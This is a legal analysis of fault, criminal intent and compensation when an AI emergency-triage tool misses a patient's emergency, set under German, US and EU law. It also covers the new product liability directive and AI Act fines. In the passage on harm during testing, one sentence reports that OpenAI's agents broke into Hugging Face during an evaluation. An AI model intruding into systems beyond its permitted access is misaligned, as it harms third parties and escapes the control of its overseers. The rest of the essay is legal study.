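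Davaanyam, Wolff and Khalaf (2021), in *Developments in German Criminal Law*, set out the arguments over the Berlin court's first verdict. Its supporters compared the race to Russian roulette, since neither driver could see whether a car was coming and only luck could prevent a crash. Opponents replied that the drivers wanted to win and so must have believed they would reach the finish. They also argued that if racing through red lights is murder when someone dies, it should be attempted murder when nobody does, and that prosecutors would be unlikely to treat it that way.

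The same objection applies to AI. If a manager who releases the tool despite a failed test has conditional intent to kill, then that manager has attempted to kill even when nobody dies.

Another criticism of the 2020 judgment is that H accepted a high danger of death, which is different from accepting a death. Anyone who is consciously negligent also knowingly creates a danger, so accepting the danger can't distinguish conscious negligence from intent. A test record marked "residual risk accepted" therefore proves only that someone accepted the danger.

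In one respect the manager's position is worse than H's. The BGH treats a driver's danger to himself as a possible sign that he trusted things would turn out well. The manager who signs the release will not be one of the patients in the waiting room, so that sign is missing.

Davaanyam and colleagues note that the US definition of recklessness covers both conditional intent and conscious negligence. A US prosecutor therefore doesn't have to prove the offender's attitude to the harm, which is hard to establish. Several German scholars have argued for a similar category. The disadvantage is that someone who sincerely expected the nurses to catch every error could fall into the same category as someone who didn't care.

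### Wilful blindness

Some laws require proof that a person knew a fact, so people could try to avoid liability by taking care not to find out. Courts respond with the doctrine of wilful blindness. The main US authority on its limits is the Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011).

SEB, a French company, had a US patent on a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one there that carried no US patent markings and copied everything except its appearance. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, without mentioning that it was a copy. The lawyer didn't find SEB's patent and wrote a favourable opinion.

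Under the Supreme Court's test, the defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court rejected the lower court's test, deliberate indifference to a known risk, as too broad because it didn't require active efforts to avoid knowledge. But Pentalpha met the stricter test too. Its chief executive knew that products for foreign markets usually lack US markings, and the judges could think of no reason for not informing the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

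Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness isn't knowledge and that courts shouldn't accept it as a substitute where a statute requires knowledge. In practice the doctrine matters only where the law requires knowledge, so an injured patient who only has to prove negligence doesn't need it.

### Six questions for a reader of the test record

A lawyer, regulator or judge can turn these tests into questions and answer them in order:

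1. Was the harm foreseeable? Look at what emergency doctors had published before the release date, the provider's own list of risks and any complaints about similar tools. If no careful provider could have foreseen the harm, it was probably an honest error.
2. Was a test for it required or customary? The requirement could come from a law, a technical standard or the company's own procedures. If there was none and competitors didn't test either, compare the cost of the test with the harm it could have prevented.
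3. Did anyone run the test? Check that it used the version on sale and enough cases to detect the problem.
4. What did it show? A test can pass, fail or be too small to support a conclusion, and a summary may hide which of these happened.
5. Who saw the result, and when? Emails, meeting minutes and file-access logs are better evidence than a distribution list.
6. What did they do about it? They may have fixed the tool, restricted its use, warned the hospital, argued that the risk was acceptable, or changed the file.

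The first four questions are mostly about negligence. The last two are needed to establish recklessness or anything worse, because those depend on what particular people believed. If the answer to the third question is no, the reader still needs to ask who decided against the test, why, and what they knew, to tell a deliberate refusal to test from an oversight.

### Six versions of the same death

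In each version below, the tool ranks the 84-year-old man too low and he dies. Only the provider's conduct before release differs. The last two columns give the likely answers, assuming a law that punishes the relevant degree of fault.

| What happened before release | US approach | German criminal law |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate tests, undiscoverable flaw | Honest error | No fault |
| Nobody tested the older group | Negligence | Negligence |
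| A test failed and nobody read the result | Negligence | Negligence |
| A manager read the failed result and accepted it | Reasonable care, negligence or recklessness, depending on the reasons | No fault, conscious negligence or conditional intent |
| Someone changed the threshold or hid the result | Wilful deception, and probably recklessness about the death | Intentional deception; attitude to the death still needs proof |
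| A manager ordered staff not to test | Wilful blindness if failure seemed highly probable | Conditional intent possible if failure seemed merely possible |

**Adequate tests, undiscoverable flaw.** The provider tested the tool on 1,200 emergencies in this age group, and it passed. The man was taking a heart drug that came on sale after the release and affects the pulse in a way no existing drug did, so no test on old records could have revealed the problem. A careful provider would still prepare for surprises. In T.J. Hooper, Hand accepted that a gale can open leaks "which no diligence can discover", but said that this was why a barge needs working pumps. The triage tool's equivalent of a pump is a nurse who rechecks patients at the bottom of the list. The provider's position also gets worse if a hospital reports the problem and nobody acts before the man arrives.

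**Nobody tested the older group.** The developers used whatever records they had and never thought about age. Muted vital signs in older patients are well known, the AI Act requires representative data, and the Hand calculation justifies the study on plausible figures. The developers were negligent, and their ignorance doesn't excuse them. If a designer had suggested the study and the head of product had rejected it to save €200,000, somebody would have been aware of the risk, and a US court could consider recklessness.

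The software reported a failed result, 3 misses in 150 cases, and the report went unread into the technical file. The responsible engineer signed it along with 40 others without opening it. A reasonable company reads its own test reports, so this is negligence, and a rather bad case of it. But the engineer didn't consciously disregard a risk, because he didn't know about the result. He was wilfully blind only if he left the report closed because he thought it probably contained bad news, not if he signed it unread out of habit.

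When a manager accepted the test result, fault depends on her reasons. The three misses were worrying but inconclusive. If she asked an emergency doctor for advice, told hospitals about the result and required them to recheck older patients every 20 minutes, she might have taken reasonable care even though a patient died. If she just wrote "ship it, nurses will catch these" and told no nurse, a US jury could well find recklessness.

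A German court would have to decide whether she seriously trusted the nurses or had resigned herself to some deaths to keep the release date. The missing warning to the hospital would count against her, since it is hard to seriously trust a safeguard one hasn't arranged. Conditional intent to kill would still be a bold finding, because the danger to any one patient was far smaller than at the Berlin crossing and the manager may have sincerely believed that the tool did better than nurses working alone.

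Two courts could hear identical evidence about a person's conduct and disagree without either making a legal mistake. In US civil cases, the jury normally decides whether someone took reasonable care. In Germany, the trial court weighs the evidence of intent, and the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) must accept the trial court's conclusion unless it contains a legal error, even if a different conclusion would have been more natural.

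**A changed threshold or a hidden result.** After seeing the three misses, someone raised the limit for older patients from 1% to 6% and put the original date on the revised plan. The deception was deliberate, but that doesn't show the person wanted or expected anyone to die. The Model Penal Code applies its mental states to each element of an offence, so a prosecutor would have to prove recklessness about the death separately. The cover-up helps prove it, because people have little reason to hide a result they think is harmless. Someone may also change a threshold for an honest reason, such as finding that the original was based on a different definition of an emergency. An honest change is recorded with its real date, an explanation and the old figure.

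The manager who signs the declaration may have seen only the altered file. If nothing in it looked odd, she made an honest mistake and the fault lies with the person who altered it.

In an early trial on 40 emergencies among older patients, the tool missed four. The head of product told the team to collect no more data on that age group, and wrote that he did not want "another number we have to explain". That looks like wilful blindness, because he probably believed that the tool would fail and acted to avoid confirming it. This conclusion depends heavily on the early trial. If he had thought the chance of failure was only one in five, he would not have believed failure was highly probable, and the charge would be recklessness. If he had stopped the data collection because the budget had run out, and suspected no problem, it would be negligence at most.

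This point might be easier to prove under German law, since conditional intent requires him only to have recognised death as possible and not entirely remote. But the prosecutor would also have to prove that he accepted it. A US prosecutor relying on wilful blindness has to prove a stronger belief and deliberate avoidance of the facts, but not acceptance.

### Knowledge spread across a company

In each version so far, one person knew, or should have known, the important facts. That was also true in Pentalpha, where the Supreme Court treated the chief executive's knowledge as the company's.

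In a larger company, the facts may be spread across several people. A tester at the triage provider knows about the three misses but thinks the tool is for patients under 65. A salesman knows that most of his customers' patients are elderly but has never seen a test report. The manager who signs the release knows that the tool is for all ages but has read only the overall results. None of them knows that the company is about to sell a tool that failed a test for the people who will use it most, although together they have the facts that show it.

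This hardly matters for negligence, because a careful company would have had a procedure for bringing these facts together. Article 17 of the AI Act requires a quality system, which ought to include such a procedure. The family can argue that the company had none or didn't follow it.

Recklessness and intent are harder to establish because they depend on a state of mind, and nobody in this example has it. Courts have differed on how to attribute a state of mind to a company. In Tesco v. Nattrass (1972), the UK's highest court looked for the people who were the company's directing mind and decided that a store manager wasn't one of them. Parliament has since made it easier to hold companies responsible for economic crimes committed by senior managers. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), a US appeals court allowed a jury to add up what different employees knew and treat the total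 as the bank's knowledge. In 2010, another US appeals court rejected that method for proving that a contractor had knowingly made false claims to the government.

The argument for adding up employees' knowledge is that a company shouldn't benefit from dividing its work so that nobody knows all the relevant facts. The company hired the tester and the salesman, profits from the work of both, and is the only one able to connect them. The objection is that combining what several innocent employees know doesn't amount to guilt. A company with 10,000 employees nearly always has someone who knows each relevant fact, so adding up their knowledge could turn almost any failure of communication into a deliberate wrong.

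A reasonable compromise is to treat the company as knowing everything its employees knew, but not as having a state of mind that none of them had. The company in the example would then be negligent, perhaps grossly so. If a senior manager had separated the testers from the sales team to keep bad news from spreading, that manager would have the state of mind that wilful misconduct requires, and the case would resemble the order not to test. The compromise still somewhat favours large companies, because in a firm of five the tester, the salesman and the signatory may be the same person, who could not claim that the knowledge was divided among colleagues.

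### Hindsight

People who know the outcome of a decision tend to think it was predictable. The provider's risk list might contain 200 entries, one of which reads "older patients may present atypically". After the man's death, that entry looks like a warning someone ignored, but beforehand it was one of 200, and studying them all at €200,000 each would have cost €40 million.

Legally, only foreseeable risk counts, but a judge or juror told to ignore the outcome may find that difficult. It helps more to look at what other people did at the time with the same information. In the T.J. Hooper case, the captain of another tug heard a mild morning forecast, saw his barometer fall slightly and took shelter. Three more tugs followed him. Judge Hand remarked that courts seldom have such evidence from impartial experts who acted on their opinions in the same circumstances.

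Hand was more careful with what people said after the storm. The captain of the Hooper testified that he would have turned back if he had received the evening forecast. Hand gave this less weight because the lawyer questioning him had called the forecast a "storm warning", and the captain had seized on those words.

An investigator of the triage tool could ask what competing providers tested in the same year. The investigator could also give the risk list and test plan to several emergency doctors, without telling them that anyone has died, and ask which further tests they would require. If most of them choose the study of older patients that the provider omitted, the need for it was probably foreseeable. If they choose ten other studies first, the provider has a good defence.

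Neither method is perfect. Competitors may refuse to disclose their test plans, and doctors who receive a file from a lawyer will guess that something went wrong. The other tug captains weren't wholly independent either, since two of them said the first had partly influenced them. Hindsight is less of a problem when the company received a failed test result before release, because the date of the result shows when the company was warned.

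### Paperwork that imitates care

A company with extensive documentation may have been careful, or it may just be good at producing documents. Pentalpha's favourable legal opinion, for example, was worthless as evidence of care. The triage provider could obtain a similarly worthless endorsement by asking a respected professor to review its tool, sending her only the overall results and publishing her favourable conclusion.

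A reader of the test record can check for this by comparing the professor's instructions, which show what she received, with the provider's internal reports to see what was missing. The reader can also check whether the assessment ever changed anything. If reviewers approved all 60 tests without asking a question or delaying a release, either the tool was unusually good or the reviewers did little checking. In the T.J. Hooper case, the barge owner claimed to have used due diligence, but the court found that the inspections of the pumps, at least, were perfunctory and that proper ones would have prevented the loss.

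A false document can do its author more harm than a missing one. In Carroll Towing, the barge's attendant made up a story to explain his absence, and the court treated the lie as positive evidence that he had no excuse.

These checks are better at catching outright deception than at catching a company that sincerely follows every procedure but never asks a difficult question. Such a company can have accurate dates, real signatures and reviewers who received everything, yet include only 150 older patients in its test because the template had no field for sample size. Its file contains no lies, so an investigator needs to know enough statistics to notice that the test was too small.

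The same checks can be unfair to small companies. Two engineers may discuss older patients for an hour, sensibly decide to restrict the tool to younger adults, and write down one sentence. A court can give them credit for the restriction because it is visible in the product. But if they discussed a risk and reasonably decided to do nothing, they may later have no evidence that they considered it.

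## Who pays compensation when an assessed system causes harm

The family of the 84-year-old man may not have to prove that anyone was careless to get compensation in the EU. Under a 1985 directive, the maker of a defective product must pay for the injuries the product causes, however careful the maker was, but lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive and settles the question by including software. It applies to products that first go on the EU market, or into use, after 8 December 2026. The old rules still apply to products released earlier.

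According to the recitals in the adopted text of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, whether customers install the software or use it through the cloud. The directive does not cover free and open-source software unless someone develops or supplies it commercially.

### When a triage tool is defective

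The family has to prove that the tool was defective, that the man suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court looks at what the public at large can expect, given factors such as the product's instructions, foreseeable use and ability to keep learning. A better product on the market isn't enough to make an older one defective, so the provider wouldn't be liable just because a competitor's tool would have caught the man's pneumonia.

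If a product is meant to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm is, the court also considers whether it failed to do so. A triage tool is arguably such a product. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line in the manual about lower accuracy in patients over 80 wouldn't protect the provider by itself.

It is less clear whether every missed emergency shows a defect. A tool that misses 0.4% of emergencies may be working as designed, and may do better than nurses alone. If the public can expect perfection, the provider has to pay for every miss, but if it can expect only a good average, one death is very weak evidence of a defect. The directive doesn't resolve this. A court could sensibly ask whether the tool was unsafe for a recognisable group, such as patients whose heart drugs keep their pulse slow. The results by subgroup would then be central evidence of how the tool performs,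 not of what the provider knew.

### Disclosure of the test records

In many European countries, claimants have had few ways to obtain a company's internal documents. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. The man's family could start with the hospital's notes, the tool's log and an emergency doctor's opinion.

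Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the evidence could include design documents, source code, training and validation data, and test reports. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also order the provider to present the evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling new documents, so a provider couldn't easily hide failures in thousands of pages of logs.

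*EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, points out that many member states don't protect communications with in-house lawyers from disclosure. An email asking the legal department whether to mention a failed test could therefore be used as evidence in court.

The provider can request evidence too. It would probably want the man's medical records, to argue that he would have died anyway.

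### Presumptions in the claimant's favour

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but requires the court to presume part of the case in certain situations. The provider can rebut each presumption.

| What the family shows | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The provider failed to disclose evidence as required | Defect | It withholds the results by age group |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | The tool keeps no log although the law requires one |
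| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm | Defect | The tool sorts the waiting list upside down for an hour |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation | The tool ranks older patients with pneumonia too low, and one dies waiting |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Nobody can trace how a language model turned a nurse's notes into a score |

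Without the presumption, this family would struggle to prove causation. Suppose 20% of patients like the man die when they get antibiotics promptly, and 40% die after a four-hour wait. Half of those who die after the long wait would have died anyway, so even if the family proved the defect, they could show only a 50% chance that it caused the death. With the presumption, the provider bears that uncertainty.

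The last row in the table probably matters most for AI. The European Parliament and Council give machine learning as an example of technical complexity, and a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is excessively difficult. The family must still show that a defect was likely, and a bad outcome and a complicated product aren't enough to do that.

Lawyers disagree about how far the presumptions shift the burden of proof. According to the recitals, the aim is to help claimants without reversing the burden. Freshfields expect a reversal in practice for AI, and Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that Sweden interprets the presumptions in a similar way. Reed Smith say that the Swedish and Finnish drafts use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". That may conflict with the directive, which generally forbids member states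 from adopting stricter or more lenient rules.

### Defences, and why an honest error can still cost money

Under Article 11, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves one of several things, including:

- that it never put the product on the market or into service
- that the defect probably arose after release
- that complying with a legal requirement caused the defect
- that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time

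The second defence is of little use to most AI providers. It doesn't apply if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can still send updates generally has that control.

The third is also narrow. The legal requirement itself must have caused the defect, so passing a conformity assessment isn't enough. The triage provider might qualify if a law had forbidden the tool to use a patient's age and the tool had missed emergencies among older people as a result.

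The fourth defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a provider can't rely on its own ignorance and may have to pay for an honest error. Suppose a contractor supplies 100,000 patient records for training, and 200 of them, all from patients on one heart drug, show the wrong pulse because of a fault. The provider checks 500 records at random and finds no errors, which would happen about 37% of the time. It then tests the tool on 1,200 older emergency patients. The tool passes because few of them take the drug, but it later ranks patients on the drug too low. A court could well decide that the provider took reasonable care. But checking every record would have revealed the fault, so the defect was discoverable and the provider has to pay.

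The defence is stronger for a heart drug that came on sale after the tool's release. But the relevant period includes the time when the provider controls the product, so once a journal reports the drug's effect, the provider probably loses the defence for later patients.

According to Reed Smith, Finland doesn't allow this defence at all, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A provider could therefore have to pay for a death in Helsinki but not for an identical one in Berlin.

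In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council justify liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. The provider can spread the cost over all its customers, which a patient's family can't do. The disadvantage is that a careful provider sometimes pays as much as a careless one, although careful testing should reduce how often it has to pay.

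The provider can't exclude or limit its liability to the injured person by contract, and national law can't cap the amount. A clause in the hospital's licence that makes nurses responsible for all decisions would not affect the family's claim. A nurse's mistake doesn't reduce what the provider owes the family either, though the patient's own fault might.

The family has three years to sue, starting when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Their right to sue generally expires ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

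### Which countries have adopted the rules

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Another twelve had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany's parliament has since passed its law too, on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an article on an Austrian business blog. Austria's justice ministry had consulted on a draft, but as of 4 December the government had still not sent a bill to parliament. That makes four countries with confirmed laws, and there may be more, since the Netherlands and Slovakia already had bills before parliament in the summer.

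A delay in passing the national law matters because a directive generally doesn't create duties for private companies until national law does. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but they can't rewrite that law. If Austria still hasn't passed its law in January, a family in Vienna that sues over a newly released tool may have to argue about whether software is a product under a 1988 act.

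### The gap before the AI Act's requirements apply

The new liability rules start almost a year before the AI Act's requirements for listed high-risk uses, which apply from 2 December 2027, and almost 20 months before those for products such as medical devices. (Enforcement of other parts of the Act began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).)

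Suppose a provider releases the triage tool in March 2027 with too few older patients in its test data. A family probably couldn't use Article 10 of the AI Act to make the court presume a defect, because the presumption requires a breach of a mandatory safety requirement and Article 10 won't yet apply. This is an inference from the wording of the two laws, since neither addresses the point directly and Freshfields don't discuss the timing. The gap will last longer for models already on sale when the requirements start, because the AI Act gives them extra time.

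The family has other options in the meantime. If the tool is a medical device, the EU's medical-device rules already bind the provider, and breaking one of their safety requirements can lead to the presumption. For other products, Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) lists the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from 11 December 2027. The presumptions about withheld evidence and excessive difficulty don't depend on the AI Act.

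A court could also use the AI Act as a guide to what the public can already expect of a safe system. The provider would reply that legislators deliberately gave companies more time to comply. That is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't show that the tool was safe.

Once the AI Act's requirements apply, courts will have to decide which ones count as product safety requirements. Freshfields think those on accuracy, data and information for users should count, because these shape the product itself. They doubt that duties concerning the provider's procedures count, among which they include risk management, documentation, human oversight and conformity assessment. But later in the same analysis, they give a missing risk management system as an example of a breach that can lead to the presumption.

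The distinction is hard to apply. Human oversight is partly a matter of design, such as whether the tool has a button that turns off the ranking. Under the recitals, a product without legally required logging is non-compliant, so at least some record-keeping duties count. A provider that skipped the conformity assessment might still have made a safe tool, so it would be odd to presume a defect from the missing assessment alone. But the family could argue that the assessment is meant to catch this kind of weakness.

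### Where fault still decides who pays

Hospitals aren't usually manufacturers, so a claim against one depends on national law and generally requires proof of fault. This changes if the hospital develops the tool itself or substantially modifies someone else's. The recitals mention products made for publicly funded services, so a public hospital wouldn't necessarily be exempt from the rules.

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover discrimination, privacy breaches or purely financial loss by themselves. Many of the AI Act's high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, mostly cause these uncovered kinds of harm. Someone denied a mortgage because of a faulty credit-scoring system would need another basis for a claim, such as discrimination law, a contract or negligence.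 ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of a JPMorgan AI agent whose customers bear any losses it causes. They couldn't recover that money under the directive.

Companies can't claim for their own losses under the directive, and it excludes property that people use only for work.

Product liability rules mostly don't cover harm during internal testing, because a manufacturer that never released the product has a complete defence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, the victim was also a company, which these rules don't compensate, so Hugging Face would have to rely on other law, such as negligence. A hospital pilot is less clear, because the provider has supplied the tool for use on real patients, and supply can count as release even if it is free, but the AI Act treats real-world testing as happening before release. The Act makes the provider liable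 for damage during such tests under the applicable liability rules, but does not specify whether those rules require fault.

Fault can also affect how companies share the compensation. Suppose the triage provider bought the module that reads nurses' notes from another company, and the module caused the error. The family can claim the full amount from either company. The one that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law, and the amount often depends on how much each was at fault. A small software company can protect itself by getting the provider to agree in advance not to seek a contribution. This agreement does not affect the family's claim.

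The hospital's contract with the provider may cap what the provider owes the hospital, for example at the price of a year's licence. Such caps are often enforceable for ordinary negligence, but many legal systems don't enforce them for deliberate wrongdoing. German law, for example, doesn't let a party exclude liability in advance for its own intentional acts.

Under German law, a liability insurer doesn't have to pay for harm that the policyholder caused intentionally and unlawfully, and California has a comparable rule for wilful acts. Deceiving a hospital about a test isn't the same as intending a patient's death, so the insurer might still have to pay, but many policies also exclude knowing breaches of duty. Jones Day report that insurers are already tightening their conditions in response to the directive. These exclusions can leave the victim without compensation, because a small provider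 that hid a failed test may not have enough money of its own to pay.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate directive for fault-based claims in 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The claimant would still have had to establish the fault. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, leaving the new product rules as the main EU liability regime for harm from AI, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026).

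In October 2026, the European Parliament debated whether to revive the withdrawn directive on AI liability (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member from Malta, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes, and she wanted AI companies treated the same way. She also wanted new rules to cover testing and development.

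On the other side, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, said that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which don't apply yet, and that it needs less regulation. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has repeatedly said that the Act is enough to deal with the risks of AI agents. Centre-right members also disagree with each other. In the same piece, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working on AI governance, names the centre-right member Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law.

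The charger comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a company whose new AI product injures a consumer will soon be liable without fault, as the charger's maker is. The AI Act doesn't fully solve the problem, because its fines don't go to victims and it has no general system of compensation. The gaps are financial loss, harm to companies and harm during testing. Bringing back the 2022 text would make some of these claims easier to prove, but it wouldn't make anyone liable without fault. It might also do little about testing, since its disclosure rules were written for high-risk systems. Van Sparrentak's version would be a bigger change. Waiting to see how courts apply the new product rules wouldn't help a company that an AI agent attacks next year, though the lack of that evidence is one argument against acting now.

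### Compliance as a defence in the United States

In most US states, breaking a safety statute without an excuse is negligence in itself if the statute aims to prevent the kind of accident that happened and protect people like the victim. Some states treat a breach only as evidence of negligence. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man died when a car hit his buggy at night. He had been driving without the lights that the law required, and New York's highest court held that this was negligence, not just evidence of it. His widow could still have recovered damages if the missing lights had played no part in the crash.

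The Restatements treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of reasonable care or of a safe product, but a jury can still find negligence or a defect, because the rules are often minimum standards and legislators can't foresee every situation. If the provider of a triage tool met every rule but knew that the tool was failing older patients, compliance would be a weak defense.

The exception is federal law that overrides state claims. Two US Supreme Court decisions about Medtronic devices show that whether it does so depends largely on how the FDA allowed the device onto the market.

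Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared the device through the 510(k) route, but in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the Court let her claims go ahead, partly because 510(k) review assessed equivalence rather than safety. The Court noted that the FDA spent about 20 hours on an average 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 hours on premarket approval.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The catheter had premarket approval from the FDA, and the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocked the Riegels' claims. State law can't impose safety requirements on such a device that differ from, or add to, the FDA's. A patient can still sue if the manufacturer broke the federal requirements and state law provides a matching claim.

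Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, pointed out that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, didn't believe that Congress had meant to take away so many people's right to compensation. Both points apply to a triage tool. The patients it moves to the front of the queue will never appear in court, and those it ranks too low may have nobody else to sue.

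Nearly all AI devices on the FDA's list came through the 510(k) route, so *Lohr* is usually the more relevant case, and patients can still bring state claims against the makers. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether they can do so for De Novo devices. In the US, the most thorough review can leave an injured patient with the fewest claims. The EU directive doesn't limit claims in this way, so a manufacturer has to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it passed a strict outside assessment.

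US law also allows punitive damages, which a jury can add to compensation to punish the defendant and deter others. Ordinary negligence isn't enough. The rules vary by state, but the claimant typically has to show something like a conscious disregard for other people's safety. California requires "clear and convincing" evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. To punish a company there for what an employee did, the claimant must also show that an officer, director or managing agent was responsible for the conduct or approved it.

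In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards would be constitutional if they were ten or more times the compensation. If a jury awarded the man's family $1 million in compensation, a memo showing that the head of product ordered staff not to test the system on older patients could cost the provider several million more in punitive damages. The EU directive provides only for compensation, so the same memo wouldn't increase an award under it.

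### Suing the assessor

An injured person may also want to sue the notified body that approved the product, especially if the manufacturer has gone bankrupt. The leading cases concern breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which secretly filled many of them with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. After PIP became insolvent, women in several countries sued TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had approved and monitored PIP's quality system.

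Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had inspected PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) referred the case, *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in 2017.

The EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that the assessment rules were meant to protect patients, but that national law decides whether an assessor that breaks them must pay compensation. Winau, Kaiser and colleagues report that many legal scholars find these conclusions hard to reconcile. Their paper, *External conformity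 assessment procedures for high-risk AI-systems*, applies the litigation to the 2021 draft of the AI Act.

Schmitt lost in Germany later in 2017 because the courts had found no breach of duty by TÜV. In 2020 the BGH decided another PIP case, brought by a health insurer. It held that patients can't rely on the contract between the manufacturer and the assessor, because the manufacturer enters it to get market access and not to protect patients. But it accepted that patients can in principle sue in tort if the assessor culpably broke rules meant to protect them.

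In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned that judgment in 2015. France's highest civil court set aside the appeal judgment in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, where the appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. Winau and colleagues describe French law as clearer and easier for victims, because it has a general rule on liability for fault that also covers financial loss.

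The PIP case shows that several parties can be responsible for the same injury to different degrees. The manufacturer committed deliberate fraud, while TÜV was accused of failing to notice it. TÜV argued that it was also a victim of the fraud. An assessor that only checks documents may well miss a good forgery.

Winau and colleagues conclude that patients could bring the same kind of tort claim in Germany against a notified body that assesses AI. The new directive doesn't make notified bodies strictly liable, so the claimant would have to prove fault. In the triage case, the family could point out that the file openly showed only 150 emergencies among the oldest patients, so the assessor could have seen the problem without uncovering a fraud.

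An assessor has an incentive to be lenient if providers can sue it for wrongly refusing a certificate but injured patients can't sue it for wrongly issuing one. In a model by Winau and colleagues, thorough assessors have higher costs than those that hand out "courtesy certificates", so price competition drives the thorough ones out and certificates become meaningless. Damages and fines can prevent this if the expected penalty for a courtesy certificate is higher than the fee.

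Suppose an assessor charges €60,000, one system in five breaks the rules, and a false certificate costs the assessor €3 million if it is discovered. If 5% of false certificates are discovered, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.05 × €3 million = €30,000, and courtesy certificates are still profitable. If 15% are discovered, the expected penalty is €90,000, and only thorough assessors stay in business. The model leaves out concern for reputation, which might also deter false certificates, and assumes that every victim who discovers a false certificate will claim. The final AI Act also provides for fines when notified bodies break their main obligations, which the 2021 draft largely left to member states.

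Most listed high-risk uses have no outside assessor to sue. If the triage tool weren't a medical device and its provider went bankrupt, the family could claim only from the hospital, the provider's insurer and any other company in the supply chain that the directive makes liable. Member states can set up compensation schemes for victims of defective products who have nobody left to claim from, but the directive doesn't require them to.

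## When fault changes the fine or makes a crime

Nobody can claim compensation until someone has been harmed, but a regulator can fine a provider before any patient is hurt, and a prosecutor can sometimes charge a manager for creating a danger or lying. A fine normally goes to the state, so the family of the 84-year-old man would get none of it.

### The AI Act's fines

Member states write the detailed rules on penalties, which can include warnings and other measures besides fines. Article 99 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, sets the maximum fines. The last two columns show the maximums for a large company with worldwide turnover of €800 million and a small one with €20 million.

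| Breach | Maximum | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using or selling a prohibited kind of AI | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €56 million | €1.4 million |
| Breaking the main duties of providers, deployers, importers, distributors or notified bodies | €15 million or 3% | €24 million | €600,000 |
| Giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request | €7.5 million or 1% | €8 million | €200,000 |

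The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized firms. The July 2026 amendment extended the lower maximum to small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices.

The second row covers a provider that never tested its tool properly. Since the amendment, it also covers a company that refuses to share documentation with a hospital that has become the provider of the company's system. It doesn't include the fundamental rights assessment in Article 27, so a hospital that never wrote one seems to face only whatever penalty its own country has set.

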